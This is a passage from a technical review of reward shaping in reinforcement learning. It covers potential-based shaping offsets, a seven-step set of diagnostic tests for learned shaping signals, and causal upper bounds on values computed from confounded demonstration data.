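| 1 | 0.9 | 0.827 | Both estimates fall, so the agent must try both steps repeatedly |

Even a perfect potential can therefore fail to guide a learner that starts from unsuitable estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learner the potential V* in a 25 × 25 grid. It did not converge within 100,000 steps when its estimates started at −1 or 1. When they started at 0 it converged quickly but took longer to settle, because untried actions still looked as good as the best ones it had found. An initial value slightly below 0 solved this. (The paper prints the value as 0.01, but its argument requires a negative number, so −0.01 is probably what they meant.)

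In a deep learner, the initial estimates come from a network with random weights and are hard to set. Müller and Kudenko therefore shift the potential instead. For every non-terminal state,

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b / (1 − γ)

This adds b to the shaped reward of every step except the one that ends the episode. The designer sets b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to cancel the effects of the initial estimates and of a constant task reward r per step. When r = 0, this is the same as subtracting Q₀ from the potential. The agent then behaves like an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values are Φ, whatever Q₀ was, because of the 2003 equivalence between potentials and initial values.

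They tested the formula in a grid with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at the goal and a potential based on the distance to it. The initial estimates were −1, 0 or 1, for which the formula gives b = −0.05, 0 and 0.05 respectively. Agents learned the shortest route within 250,000 steps only when b had the value the formula gives for their initial estimate. With any other combination, their performance did not improve, although the potential ranked every state correctly.

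The shift can cause a new problem when each step has a negative reward. With a reward of −1 per step and initial estimates of 0, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. The reward for the last step of an episode is then 20 higher than before, even if the episode ended because the agent ran out of time. Some runs with the matching shift learned the route very quickly, while others got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

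The general pattern also held for DQN, though less sharply:

- In Mountain Car, an agent has to build up speed to drive out of a valley, at a cost of 1 per step. Only b = 0 and b = 1 led to policies that solved it reliably, and b = 1, the value that cancels the step cost, gave the best ones.
- In Cart Pole, which pays 1 per step, shaping with b at or below 0 sped up learning. With b above 0, the agents' performance stayed close to zero.

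A potential can also be too large. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, all other task rewards are 0 and the agent's estimates start at 0, the first arrival at the goal raises the estimate only if the preceding state's potential is below 1. The potential in VLM-PBRS meets this condition because it never exceeds 0.9.

A system that learns its potential may rank states correctly but still add an unhelpful constant to their values. This constant is harder to control when the potential changes, because the agent's estimates change as well. Müller and Kudenko leave changing potentials to future work. Shifting the potential by a constant also could not fix the dead end in the maze, since it changes the rewards for moving right and moving up by the same amount.

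### The wrong learner

An outer loop that trains a shaping reward relies on an assumption about how the agent will respond to it, and the real agent may respond very differently. In the corridor, the bonus of 0.5 per step to the right suits the short-sighted learner that ExploRS assumes, but it traps a far-sighted learner in a loop. ExploRS can't detect this problem from the assumed learner, so it can correct the reward only after the bonus has lowered the real agent's task returns.

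An experiment in Devidze's thesis suggests that adapting rewards to the learner speeds up learning, even when the designer already knows an optimal policy. In the four-room grid, this expert designer either set the rewards once or kept adapting them to the learner's current policy. Devidze tested both versions on a learner that started with random moves and on a varied group of five learners that started with a tendency to make mistakes at doorways. The adaptive rewards led to faster learning in both cases, and their advantage was larger in the group. The test covered only small environments, and Devidze warns that adaptive rewards could also make learning unstable.

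### The wrong tasks

Training on related tasks can reintroduce the dead end even when the network could represent the right potential. Suppose a system has learned V* perfectly on maps without walls. Its potential at distance d is then 0.9^(d−1), which gives 0.81 in cell A and 0.9 in cell B. If the potential stays the same in the maze with walls, the shaping rewards from A are:

- Right, into the dead end: 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0
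- Up, towards the way round: 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154

A shaping reward of 0 is what V* pays for a best action, so the potential recommends the dead end.

Zou and colleagues gave their network four images of each maze, one of which marked the obstacles. On their open maps that image was always blank, so training on them couldn't teach the network what a mark in it meant. They trained a separate prior for maps with obstacles, where each square had a 20% chance of containing one, and drew the test maps from the same distribution as the training maps. The results therefore show that a prior transfers to new maps of the kind it was trained on, but not how well it would work on other kinds.

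The potential can also be inaccurate on maps that the training distribution covers. Training minimizes the average error, so a layout that rarely occurs has little influence on the potential. The network's last layers take input of a fixed size, so the prior for 10 × 10 maps cannot process an 8 × 8 map without some conversion.

### How much of the claim survives

Taken literally, Li and colleagues' objection to prior knowledge "over the potential function" applies to only one of the six methods they cite, because only the one by Zou and colleagues learns a potential. Li and colleagues' appendix describes the six more accurately, as methods whose learned signal serves as an exploration bonus or a supplement to the task reward. "Nontrivial optimization" is also a poor description of AIRS, which compares running averages to choose between fixed formulas.

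If Zou and colleagues' potential is wrong, the agent learns more slowly, but the best policy stays the same as long as the potential has stopped changing and is 0 at the end of each episode. An error is more serious in the other five methods because the rewards they add can change which policy is best, as the bonus in the maze did.

Neural networks can represent almost any function, so a parametric form need not restrict a method much. A network that sees the walls, for example, could fix the problem with the distance-based potential by learning to avoid the dead end. But a network can use only the inputs it receives, and its flexibility does not determine the weight of the bonus, the model of the learner or the choice of training tasks.

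Flexibility can also slow learning. In the cartpole tests by Hu and colleagues, an agent using a single weight learned faster than one using BiPaRS whenever one correction suited every state. A designer therefore has to guess how complicated the correction will be.

Methods based on counts seem to assume even less. In one robot task, SASR's success rates came to track the robot's height, a sensible measure learned from experience. But in a continuous space, the counts depend on the kernel width h.

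In the maze, suppose the agent has visited B in 30 failed attempts and reached G in 30 successful ones. B and G are two squares apart, with a wall between them that the kernel ignores. Counting only these visits, SASR's average success rate for B is:

| Kernel width h | Weight of each success at G | Average success rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

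The agent never succeeded from B, yet a wide kernel makes B look promising. A very narrow kernel would avoid this, but it would treat almost every state in a continuous space as new, and the success rates would be little more than random numbers. A designer who groups states for ExploRS's visit bonus faces the same choice. If a group is too large, the bonus fades before the agent has explored all of it, and if the groups are too small, everything remains novel.

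The best counterargument is that some of these methods can detect and correct a bad assumption. Hu and colleagues tested BiPaRS on five simulated robots with a shaping reward that favoured small joint forces, which conflicted with moving well. On the one-legged Hopper, two versions of BiPaRS first reduced the forces and then increased them, and ended up performing far better than the methods that used the shaping reward as given. AIRS can also turn off its bonuses.

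Learning such corrections takes experience. In the cartpole test with a reversed shaping reward, agents that started with weights from an earlier run learned much faster than agents that had to learn them from scratch. The outer loop can also correct f only by reweighting it, so BiPaRS can change the sign of f but cannot add a reward where f is 0. Hu and colleagues had already scaled f by hand for each robot to match the size of the task reward.

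Learning the shaping signal does leave assumptions in place, and wrong ones do harm. In the literature on these methods, for example, an agent trained with ICM is drawn to a television it controls. But Li and colleagues have not shown that the risk is as large as with a hand-written reward. A designer can choose a kernel width or a bonus weight without knowing where the goal is or how to reach it, but needs that knowledge to write a distance reward by hand. Finding a good weight, however, often means training on the task several times, which also puts knowledge of the task into the method.

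Their own alternative also requires some prior knowledge, namely an upper limit on the reward for a single step. If the designer sets that limit too low, the proof behind the method's potential no longer applies.

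## Checking whether a learned signal helps or misleads the agent

A designer can rarely tell in advance whether a bonus weight or a set of training tasks suits a new problem. Seven tests, run in order, can expose most bad choices. Much of the evidence for these tests comes from studies from 2019 to 2023, so the exact scores apply to the learners of that time.

### 1. Score the agent on the task reward alone

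An agent that trains on R + F tends to collect more of R + F over time, whether or not it gets better at the task. In the corridor with the 0.5 bonus, an agent that switches from entering the goal to looping raises its shaped return while its task return falls to 0. A plot of shaped return would show only improvement, so the designer should plot task return throughout training. If task return stays at 0 for a long time, the number of steps before the first task reward is a useful second measure.

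In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how such gaps arise. They wrote nine flawed "proxy" rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated epidemic, a simulated diabetes patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, enlarging the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment, and scored them on the true reward. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

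In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy paid for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge. Large ones learned to stop on the ramp, so that nobody on the motorway had to slow down. With invented numbers, suppose 20 cars each have to cover a kilometre:

| | Average speed (proxy) | Average journey (true objective) |
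|---|---|---|
| The last car merges, and all drive at 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| The last car waits, takes 10 minutes, and the other 19 drive at 25 m/s | 23.75 m/s while it waits | 68 s |

Checking that the proxy and the true reward were correlated would not have been enough. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes, both early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. It was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell. In another Riverraid test, both rewards rose at first, but further training lowered the true reward, so a short trial would have missed the decline.

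Accuracy on recorded data doesn't establish that a learned reward will help the agent. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a very poor policy, mainly because training the policy changes which situations the agent meets. Suppose a model is exactly right on 999 of 1,000 recorded transitions and gives a reward that is 1 too high on the last. Its average error is only 0.001, but if the agent can repeat that transition on every step, the error adds 100 to its discounted return at γ = 0.99.

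Pan and colleagues trained their agents on the proxy alone, while a shaped agent usually still receives the task reward R. Their results therefore apply most directly to methods that replace R, such as SORS, and to bonuses large enough to outweigh it.

### 2. Compare with an unshaped agent that gets equal data and tuning

A good task return does not show that the shaping signal caused it. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, first published in 2020, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added several curiosity bonuses to the same learner, Rainbow, and compared them with ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action on a small share of steps. The bonuses were ICM, RND and two versions of pseudo-counts, which use a statistical model of the screen to estimate how often the agent has seen something similar. The tests covered 60 Atari games. Each agent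 trained for 200 million frames, with five runs per game.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-count methods averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the baseline. On the other six games with sparse rewards, there was no visible difference between the bonuses and ε-greedy, except that ε-greedy did clearly better on Gravitar. Over all 60 games, the bonuses improved a few scores and lowered others by about as much. A selection of average scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training, shows how uneven the effects were:

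| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,840 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 62.0 | 4.6 | 60.5 |

With five runs per game, one or two lucky ones could account for an average like ICM's on Private Eye.

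Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress in exploration may have come from better learners and longer training, not from better bonuses. In the workshop version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), they explain that they used only RND's bonus formula and left out other techniques that were critical to the score in the original RND paper. Isolating the bonus makes the comparison fair, but it probably understates how well the complete method performs.

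"Equal data" has to include any meta-training. Suppose a system spends 10 million steps learning a potential, which then cuts the training for each new task from 500,000 steps to 200,000. Each task saves 300,000 steps, and

10,000,000 / 300,000 ≈ 33.3

so the method pays off from the 34th task. By then it has used 16.8 million steps, compared with 17 million without shaping. The result depends heavily on what the designer counts:

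| Case | Meta-training | Unshaped steps per task | Shaped steps per task | Tasks needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 million | 500,000 | 200,000 | 34 |
| Tuning also speeds up the unshaped agent | 10 million | 300,000 | 200,000 | 100 |
| The designer needs five meta-training runs to find good settings | 50 million | 500,000 | 200,000 | 167 |

All three figures assume that the later tasks resemble the training tasks closely enough for the savings to last.

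### 3. Sweep the weight of the bonus

The next test is to train with a wide range of bonus weights, including 0. If performance peaks at a single weight, the training the method requires includes the runs needed to find that weight for each new task.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.0001 and 0.5 for the CTS pseudo-counts on Montezuma's Revenge, and 0.0005 worked best. They suspected that tuning on such a hard game had made the agents explore too much elsewhere, so they repeated the sweep on five other games, most of which need little exploration. The best weight fell to 0.0001 for the pseudo-counts and stayed at 0.00005 for RND. Retuning raised scores on the tuning games, but neither bonus did better on other easy games, and both were still of limited value over the whole collection.

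A sweep can also make a useless bonus look helpful. If a designer tries eight weights for a bonus that has no effect and keeps the best average score, that score will be, on average, about 1.4 standard errors above the true mean, assuming normally distributed noise. The designer can correct for this by running the chosen weight again with new random seeds and letting the unshaped agent try as many settings of its own, such as learning rates. A sweep in a second environment is also useful, because a weight that is harmless in an empty room can be harmful in a maze.

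### 4. Add a source of noise

To test whether a curiosity bonus rewards randomness, the designer can give the agent a button that changes a picture at random. The agent must control when the picture changes, as with the television remote, and the set of pictures should be very large.

Noise can make the task harder for any learner, so the comparison needs four agents. With invented success rates:

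| | No noise | Noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Bonus | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Here the noise alone lowers performance by 0.05, and the bonus accounts for the other 0.50 of the drop. The designer should also record the average bonus per press of the button. If it falls towards zero, the bonus is only fading slowly, and longer training may solve the problem. If it levels off above zero, the agent can go on collecting it forever.

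This test suits curiosity bonuses, but a reward that the outer loop trains on task return needs a different disturbance. Bahrpeyma recommends supplying a misleading signal and measuring how far performance drops, as Hu and colleagues did when they reversed the shaping reward in cartpole. For a method that ranks attempts, a small distracting reward would serve the same purpose.

### 5. Check the policy where the optimum is known

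In a large task, a designer who sees a mediocre score can't tell whether the shaping signal has changed the best policy or the agent has simply not found it yet. A small grid world separates the two. Value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each state's value from those of its neighbours until the numbers stop changing, gives the exact optimum. The test has three steps:

1. Compute the best policy for R, and its task return.
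2. Freeze the learned F, compute the best policy for R + F, and measure its task return.
3. Compare both with the task return of the trained agent.

If the second return is lower than the first, the signal rewards the wrong behaviour, and more training will not help. If the two returns are equal but the agent does worse, the problem is in the learning. A bonus that fades with experience needs this check at several points in training because each frozen version of the bonus defines a different task.

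Even in tiny environments, people easily write a reward whose best policy is not the best policy for the task. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and cannot eat while it is thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. In this study, 53% of the experts made the mistake.

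Booth and colleagues found that the experts tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, although an agent maximizes the sum of its rewards. For example, suppose a designer sets the reward to 1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. The order looks sensible, but the best policy for this reward never eats and scores 0 on the task. An agent that stands at the water and drinks on every step is thirsty at most a tenth of the time, so it averages at least 0.72 per step. If the food is six steps away, an agent that walks back and forth between food and water averages only about 0.6, because it is thirsty on every return journey.

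A much smaller reward for drinking avoids the trap. In the best reward function that Singh, Lewis and Barto found for a version of this task in 2009, being hungry but not thirsty was worth only 0.04 more than being both hungry and thirsty.

A learned signal that passes in a small grid may still fail in a larger task, where it may depend on inputs that the grid lacks. A failure in the grid is more informative than a pass because the designer can examine the specific policy that failed.

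### 6. Switch the signal off late in training

Once the agent's task return has levelled off, the designer can save the agent and continue training several copies for the same number of steps, one with the shaping signal and another on R alone. If the second copy improves, the signal was limiting the agent's return. If nothing changes, the agent no longer needs the signal. If the second copy gets worse and stays worse, the agent still depended on the signal, perhaps because it had not yet learned the task values well enough.

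A short dip in performance after the shaping reward is removed is weak evidence about whether it helped, because the agent's value estimates still include that reward and need time to adjust. With a table of Q-values and a fixed potential, adding Φ(s) to every entry for state s corrects the estimates at once. With other bonuses, the designer can retrain the value estimates on R for a while before letting the policy change.

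Bahrpeyma suggests a further comparison, in which the shaping function stays on but stops adapting. If a third copy run this way does as well as the copy whose signal keeps changing, the later adaptation was unnecessary. He also recommends comparing any adaptive method with the best available fixed potential, since beating an unshaped agent shows only that shaping helps, not that the signal needs to change.

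Training for longer doesn't replace this test. Ali Taïga and colleagues extended some of their runs to a billion frames. In the games with sparse rewards, most scores stayed flat or fell, and on Montezuma's Revenge only RND improved. They suggest that the bonus may collapse once an agent stops making progress. Without the third copy, a designer could think the bonus had faded because the agent no longer needed it.

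### 7. Repeat with another learning algorithm

A shaping signal that passes every test so far may still work with only one learner. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if another reward function does worse with the learner the designer tested but better across a wider range of learners. Suppose reward X scores 90 with Q-learning but averages 40 over four algorithms, while reward Y scores 80 and averages 75. A designer who tests only Q-learning will choose X.

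They looked for this effect with 5,196 reward functions for the food-and-water task. They trained Q-learners with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and with two learning rates, and also compared the deep learners PPO, A2C and DDQN. In most settings they trained ten agents per reward function. Some reward functions worked well in one setting and badly in another, and their rankings were largely uncorrelated between settings. In the study with experts, 68% overfitted their reward function to the algorithm or settings they chose.

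These rewards were hand-written for a very small world, so the percentages may not carry over to learned rewards. But an outer loop that trains a reward with a single learner has at least as much opportunity to overfit, because it searches for what suits that learner. Overfitting matters if the reward will be used with other learners or to compare algorithms, but not if the designer will only ever use the one learner. For example, if researchers remove a component from a learner and its score falls, the cause may be that the reward was fitted to the complete version.

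The Atari results suggest the same for curiosity bonuses. In 2018, RND with PPO scored far above the unshaped agent on Private Eye and Venture, but RND with Rainbow showed no visible advantage on either game. Rainbow replays surprising transitions more often, and Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that it may therefore already get much of a bonus's benefit from a rare success. The two studies also differed in training length and in the techniques used alongside the bonus, so the learning algorithm is only one possible cause of the difference.

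### From a symptom to the next test

Designers still have to assemble these tests themselves. In his 2026 review, Bahrpeyma found no benchmark that combines naturally sparse rewards, prior knowledge of adjustable quality, targets that change during training, and long tasks made of many parts. He warns that when researchers create a sparse task by removing feedback from a dense one, the task can keep a smooth structure that a learned potential exploits, so success on it may not transfer.

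| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped return rises while task return falls | The bonus outweighs the task reward | Solve the shaped task exactly in a small grid |
| Task return stays at 0 | The signal does not lead the agent to a first reward | Count the new states it reaches, with and without the signal |
| The gain disappears when the unshaped agent gets equal tuning | The gain came from the tuning | Rerun the best settings of both agents with new seeds |
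| The best weight differs widely between tasks | The size of the bonus does not fit both tasks | Sweep the weight in a third task, and count the runs as a cost |
| The agent stays near the noise and the bonus per visit levels off | The bonus rewards randomness | Repeat with a bonus whose prediction target is not random, such as RND |
| Task return rises after the signal goes off | The signal distorts the final policy | Switch it off earlier in new runs |
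| The signal helps only one learner | The signal is overfitted to that learner | Change the discount factor and learning rate one at a time |

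## Computing a potential from earlier data by bounding values

Li and colleagues criticize methods that learn the shaping signal during training. They propose computing a potential beforehand from recordings of other agents doing the task. Standard estimates of V* from such recordings are inaccurate if the demonstrators could see something that the learner can't, so they compute an upper bound on V* that allows for this hidden information and use the bound as Φ.

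### A demonstrator who sees more than the learner

An unobserved confounder is something that influences both a recorded action and its outcome but is missing from the record. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that has to walk ten places along a hallway. The robot can take small or big steps, and it is either stable or unstable:

- From the stable state, a small step moves it forward and keeps it stable. A big step leaves it in place and makes it unstable.
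- From the unstable state, a hidden coin toss decides which step size works this time. The right size moves the robot forward, earns 1 and makes it stable. The wrong size costs 1 and leaves it unstable.

The learner can't see the coin, so a step from the unstable state earns 0 on average. Its best policy is to take small steps and stay stable. (The printed rules pay 1 for each of these steps, but the paper's values fit a reward of 0.5, with 1 for the last step. A stable start is then worth 9 × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5.)

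A competent demonstrator who sees the coin walks differently. It takes a big step to become unstable, then picks the size that works. Every unstable step in its record succeeds, so being unstable looks harmless. An incompetent demonstrator always picks the wrong size. The values at the start of the hallway are:

| Source of the values | Unstable | Stable | Advantage of being stable |
|---|---|---|---|
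| True optimal values for the learner | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Naive estimate, competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Naive estimate, incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Upper bounds from both records | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

As a potential, the first naive estimate gives the robot no reason to become stable, and the second penalizes it for doing so. More recordings from the same demonstrators would not help, because they would have the same gap. The upper bounds are far too high, but they favour the right state. (The paper's appendix gives them as 7.6 and 9.3, which also lie above the true values and favour stability.)

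### The causal Bellman equation

The bound rests on a simple division of the record. In some visits to state s the demonstrator took action x, and the record contains the result. In the other visits it did something else, and nobody knows what x would have done. Li and colleagues use the recorded results for the first group and assume the best possible result for the second:

V̄_h(s) = max over x of [ P(x | s) · (R̃(s, x) + average of V̄_{h+1}(s′)) + P(not x | s) · (b + max of V̄_{h+1}) ]

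- P(x | s) is the share of recorded visits to s in which the demonstrator took x.
- R̃(s, x) is the average reward in those visits. The average of V̄_{h+1}(s′) is taken over the states that followed.
- P(not x | s) is the share of visits in which the demonstrator took another action.
- b is the highest reward a single step can pay, which the designer must know. The last term adds the highest bound of any state at the next step.

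The calculation starts after the last step H, where V̄ is 0, and works backwards. Rewards are undiscounted because the task has a fixed length.

Take the unstable robot with one step left and b = 1. Each demonstrator takes a small step in half of its visits, so the bounds for a small step are:

- Competent record: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1
- Incompetent record: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0

A big step gives the same two numbers. Because each record yields a valid upper bound, Li and colleagues take the minimum over all datasets that contain the state. Here the minimum is 0, which is the true value. The incompetent demonstrator's record is the more informative one because it includes the failures.

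### When the bound is wrong or useless

The equation doesn't assume a particular form for the value function, but it requires a correct reward ceiling. If the designer sets b to 0.5 in the example, the incompetent record gives 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, which is below the true value of 0.

The bound also depends on which actions the data contain. The competent demonstrator never takes a small step when stable. The equation would handle this safely by assuming the best possible outcome for that action, but the published algorithm skips any action that a dataset lacks. With one step left, the algorithm therefore considers only the big step, and its "upper bound" is 0, which is below the 0.5 that a small step is worth. The paper's proof of convergence assumes that every action appears in every state, so it doesn't cover this case. The published bounds for the robot are nevertheless at or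 above the true values everywhere in the hallway.

A valid bound may still be uninformative. Suppose a task lasts 20 steps and gives no rewards, and the demonstrator chooses evenly among four actions. With b = 1, the optimistic term adds 0.75 at every step, so the bound at the start is 15 in every state. The true value is 0, and a potential that is the same everywhere gives no guidance. With 20 actions, the bound would be 19. The gap between the bound and the true value does not shrink as the dataset grows, because it comes from what the demonstrators never tried. Demonstrators who behave differently can reduce it, as they did for the robot.

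### How an upper bound saves exploration

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analysed when prior knowledge of values reduces the data an agent needs. (This is a different Gupta from the one behind behaviour alignment.) They assume that someone supplies an approximation Ṽ that is correct within a factor β:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

Their algorithm leaves the reward unchanged. It builds a model of the environment from visit counts and gives rarely tried actions a bonus, as the older algorithm UCBVI does. It uses Ṽ to set the size of the bonus, which would otherwise depend on the length of the episode, and caps the agent's value estimates at βṼ.

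The cap lets the agent avoid exploring whole regions. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a corridor, in a state with value 10. The goal is to the left, and a step to the right leads to a state with value 8. The agent receives no reward along the way. If β = 1.2, the cap on the right-hand state is at most 9.6. Once the agent has tried the step to the right often enough, its estimate of that step's value falls below 10 and it stops going right, so it never has to explore the states further along. If β = 1.5, the cap could be as high as 12, and the agent may have to explore the right-hand side to rule it out.

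The number of visits needed to rule out an action grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the cap and the value of the best action. In the example, the gap is at least 0.4 when β = 1.2 and at least 1.2 when β = 1.1, so β = 1.1 requires roughly a ninth as many visits.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in small mazes. Shaping helped most in a double corridor, where half of the states were irrelevant. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads in the same direction. Accuracy mattered more in the corridors than in an open grid, which has many routes to the goal. They made Ṽ by randomly rescaling the true V*, so the experiments measure how much such knowledge helps without testing a way to obtain it.

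### A Q-learner built around the bound

Li and colleagues obtain the knowledge from recordings and give it to a learner that needs no model. Their Q-UCB Shaping modifies Q-UCB, a form of Q-learning with a bonus for rarely tried actions. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + V(s′) + bonus

where the bonus is proportional to Φ_max · √(H/t). H is the number of steps in an episode, t is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state, and Φ_max is the largest potential. V(s′) is the highest Q-value in s′, capped at Φ(s′).

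There are three changes from plain Q-UCB:

1. The reward includes the shaping term.
2. The bonus and the cap depend on Φ instead of H. If H = 20 and Φ_max = 10, the bonus is half as large, so it takes a quarter as many visits to fall to a given size.
3. The Q-values start at 0 instead of H.

Starting the value estimates at 0 works well when Φ is an upper bound on V*, because the correct value of a state in the shaped task, V* − Φ, is then 0 or less. The agent therefore begins with optimistic estimates and keeps trying actions until experience lowers them. By the 2003 equivalence, the shaping term alone has the same effect as starting an unshaped table at Φ. The smaller bonus and the cap are separate changes.

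The guarantee concerns regret, the total return the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. If the best policy earns 5 per episode and the agent earns 3, 4 and 5 in its first three episodes, its regret is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. The theorem has one main condition, which Li and colleagues call conservative optimism:

V*(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ H

for every state and step, with rewards of at most 1. The expected regret is then at most of the order of

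sum of H⁵ · log(SAT)/Δ over actions the potential can rule out + sum of H⁶ · log(SAT)/Δ over all others

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. Δ is the smallest amount, at any step, by which an action falls short of the best one. Plain Q-UCB has H⁶ for every action, so with H = 20 the potential lowers the upper limit on regret by a factor of 20 for the actions it can rule out, though there may be few or none. The full theorem replaces H⁵ and H⁶ with H³Φ_max² and H⁴Φ_max², so a smaller valid bound also helps with the remaining actions. Because these are only upper limits, the actual saving may be quite different.

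### Windy grid worlds

The experiments used small MiniGrid worlds in which wind pushed the agent off course. If the agent stepped right while the wind blew from the north, it also moved down one square. The wind was visible to the demonstrators but not to the learner. The reward was -0.1 for each step, 0.2 for a coin, and -1 for touching lava, which ended the episode.

In one world, the wind blew from the north 80% of the time. One demonstrator took a risky northern route but moved only when the air was still, so its record made that route look safe. A learner that steps along the northern edge of the lava without seeing the wind would be blown into it four times out of five.

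Li and colleagues supplied recordings from three demonstrators in each world and compared several potentials, with three random seeds. The baselines took the minimum, maximum or average of the naive values. They also tried BCQ, a neural network that learns from recordings. The share of states in which the learned policy was optimal was:

| Method | Empty room | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze |
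|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-UCB without shaping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Causal upper bound | 76% | 70% | 81% | 90% |
| Minimum naive value | 72% | 49% | 30% | 24% |
| Maximum naive value | 73% | 52% | 59% | 33% |
| Average naive value | 74% | 50% | 49% | 24% |
| BCQ | 79% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| BCQ combined with shaping | 88% | 31% | 22% | 3% |

The first row, plain Q-UCB, is a poor comparison. Li and colleagues expected it to fail here because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with estimates that are far too high. The other potentials, which are a fairer test, did about as well as the causal bound in the empty room, where the hidden wind matters little. The causal bound was clearly better in the lava worlds, especially in the maze, where two of the three coins were traps for an agent that couldn't observe the wind. This is good evidence that the bound handles confounding in tasks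 with small state tables and episodes of at most 20 steps.

### Upper and lower bounds without hidden causes

If the demonstrators saw only what the learner sees, the recorded data support tighter bounds. In *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, Reboul and Halconruy (2025) work backwards through the data twice, adding a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound U, then subtracting it to get a lower bound W. Like Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, they use the results to set the bonus and cap the estimates, without changing the reward.

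The lower bound helps when all values are high. If every state is worth between 0.9 and 1, an upper bound of 1 alone leaves a range of 0 to 1, and adding a lower bound of 0.9 narrows it to 0.9 to 1. In tests on such tasks, using both bounds reduced regret more than using only the upper bound.

The gap between U and W comes from sampling error, so it shrinks with more data, roughly in proportion to 1/√K for K recordings. The proof assumes that rewards are known and that the demonstrator has some chance of reaching every state. The bound it gives on the gap is very pessimistic. In a ten-step task where 1% of recordings reach the rarest state, the bound's main term is about 41 for 6,000 recordings, although no value can exceed 10. Reboul and Halconruy still measured gains with 6,000 recordings.

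They also tried adding the recorded transitions to the agent's own visit counts, which lowered regret more than their method did with the same amount of data. Their method is therefore mainly useful when the agent isn't allowed to see the recordings, for instance because they are confidential. But adding the transitions directly would be dangerous with a hidden confounder, because the learner would wrongly learn from the competent robot's record that either step size always works.

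### Continuous control and the return of neural networks

The causal equation needs a table of states and the probability of each action. A robot with continuous joint forces has neither, because the probability of any exact force is zero. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, prove a discounted version of the equation and then approximate it with neural networks:

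| In the equation | In the implementation |
|---|---|
| Table of upper bounds | A neural network |
| Probability of the recorded action | Density of a Gaussian model of the demonstrator |
| Maximum over actions | Average over recorded actions |
| Best next state anywhere | Best nearby state, from a Gaussian model of state changes |
| Known reward ceiling b | Largest reward in the recordings |

The parametric assumptions that Li and colleagues criticized therefore return. The result is also no longer certain to be an upper bound, because an average over actions can be lower than the maximum and the weights in the equation are densities, which need not add up to 1. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre.

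Juliani and colleagues also multiply the shaping term by a weight, chosen for each robot from 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. This keeps the potential form, but a potential scaled by 0.001 will rarely exceed V*. Their list of settings also gives a discount factor of 1 for the shaping term and 0.99 for the agent. If they ran it that way, the 1999 guarantee does not hold. For example, moving from a state with potential 20 to one with potential 50 and staying there would earn 30 in shaping reward, while staying in the first state would earn 0. With both discount factors at 0.99, each would total −20.

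They created confounding by hiding some of the robot's sensor readings from the learner but not from the demonstrators. The base learner was SAC, and the comparisons included potentials from CQL, which learns cautious value estimates from recordings, and a recurrent SAC with a memory of earlier observations. In a selection of the 18 tasks, the best average returns were:

| Robot and hidden reading | SAC | CQL potential | Recurrent SAC | Causal potential |
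|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, all four angles | 304 | 557 | 460 | 305 |
| HalfCheetah, front tip angle | 2,013 | 2,039 | 7,957 | 2,055 |
| Walker2D, forward velocity | 3,640 | 3,766 | 1,105 | 4,295 |
| Ant, angular velocity of torso | 3,750 | 3,190 | 1,225 | 2,963 |

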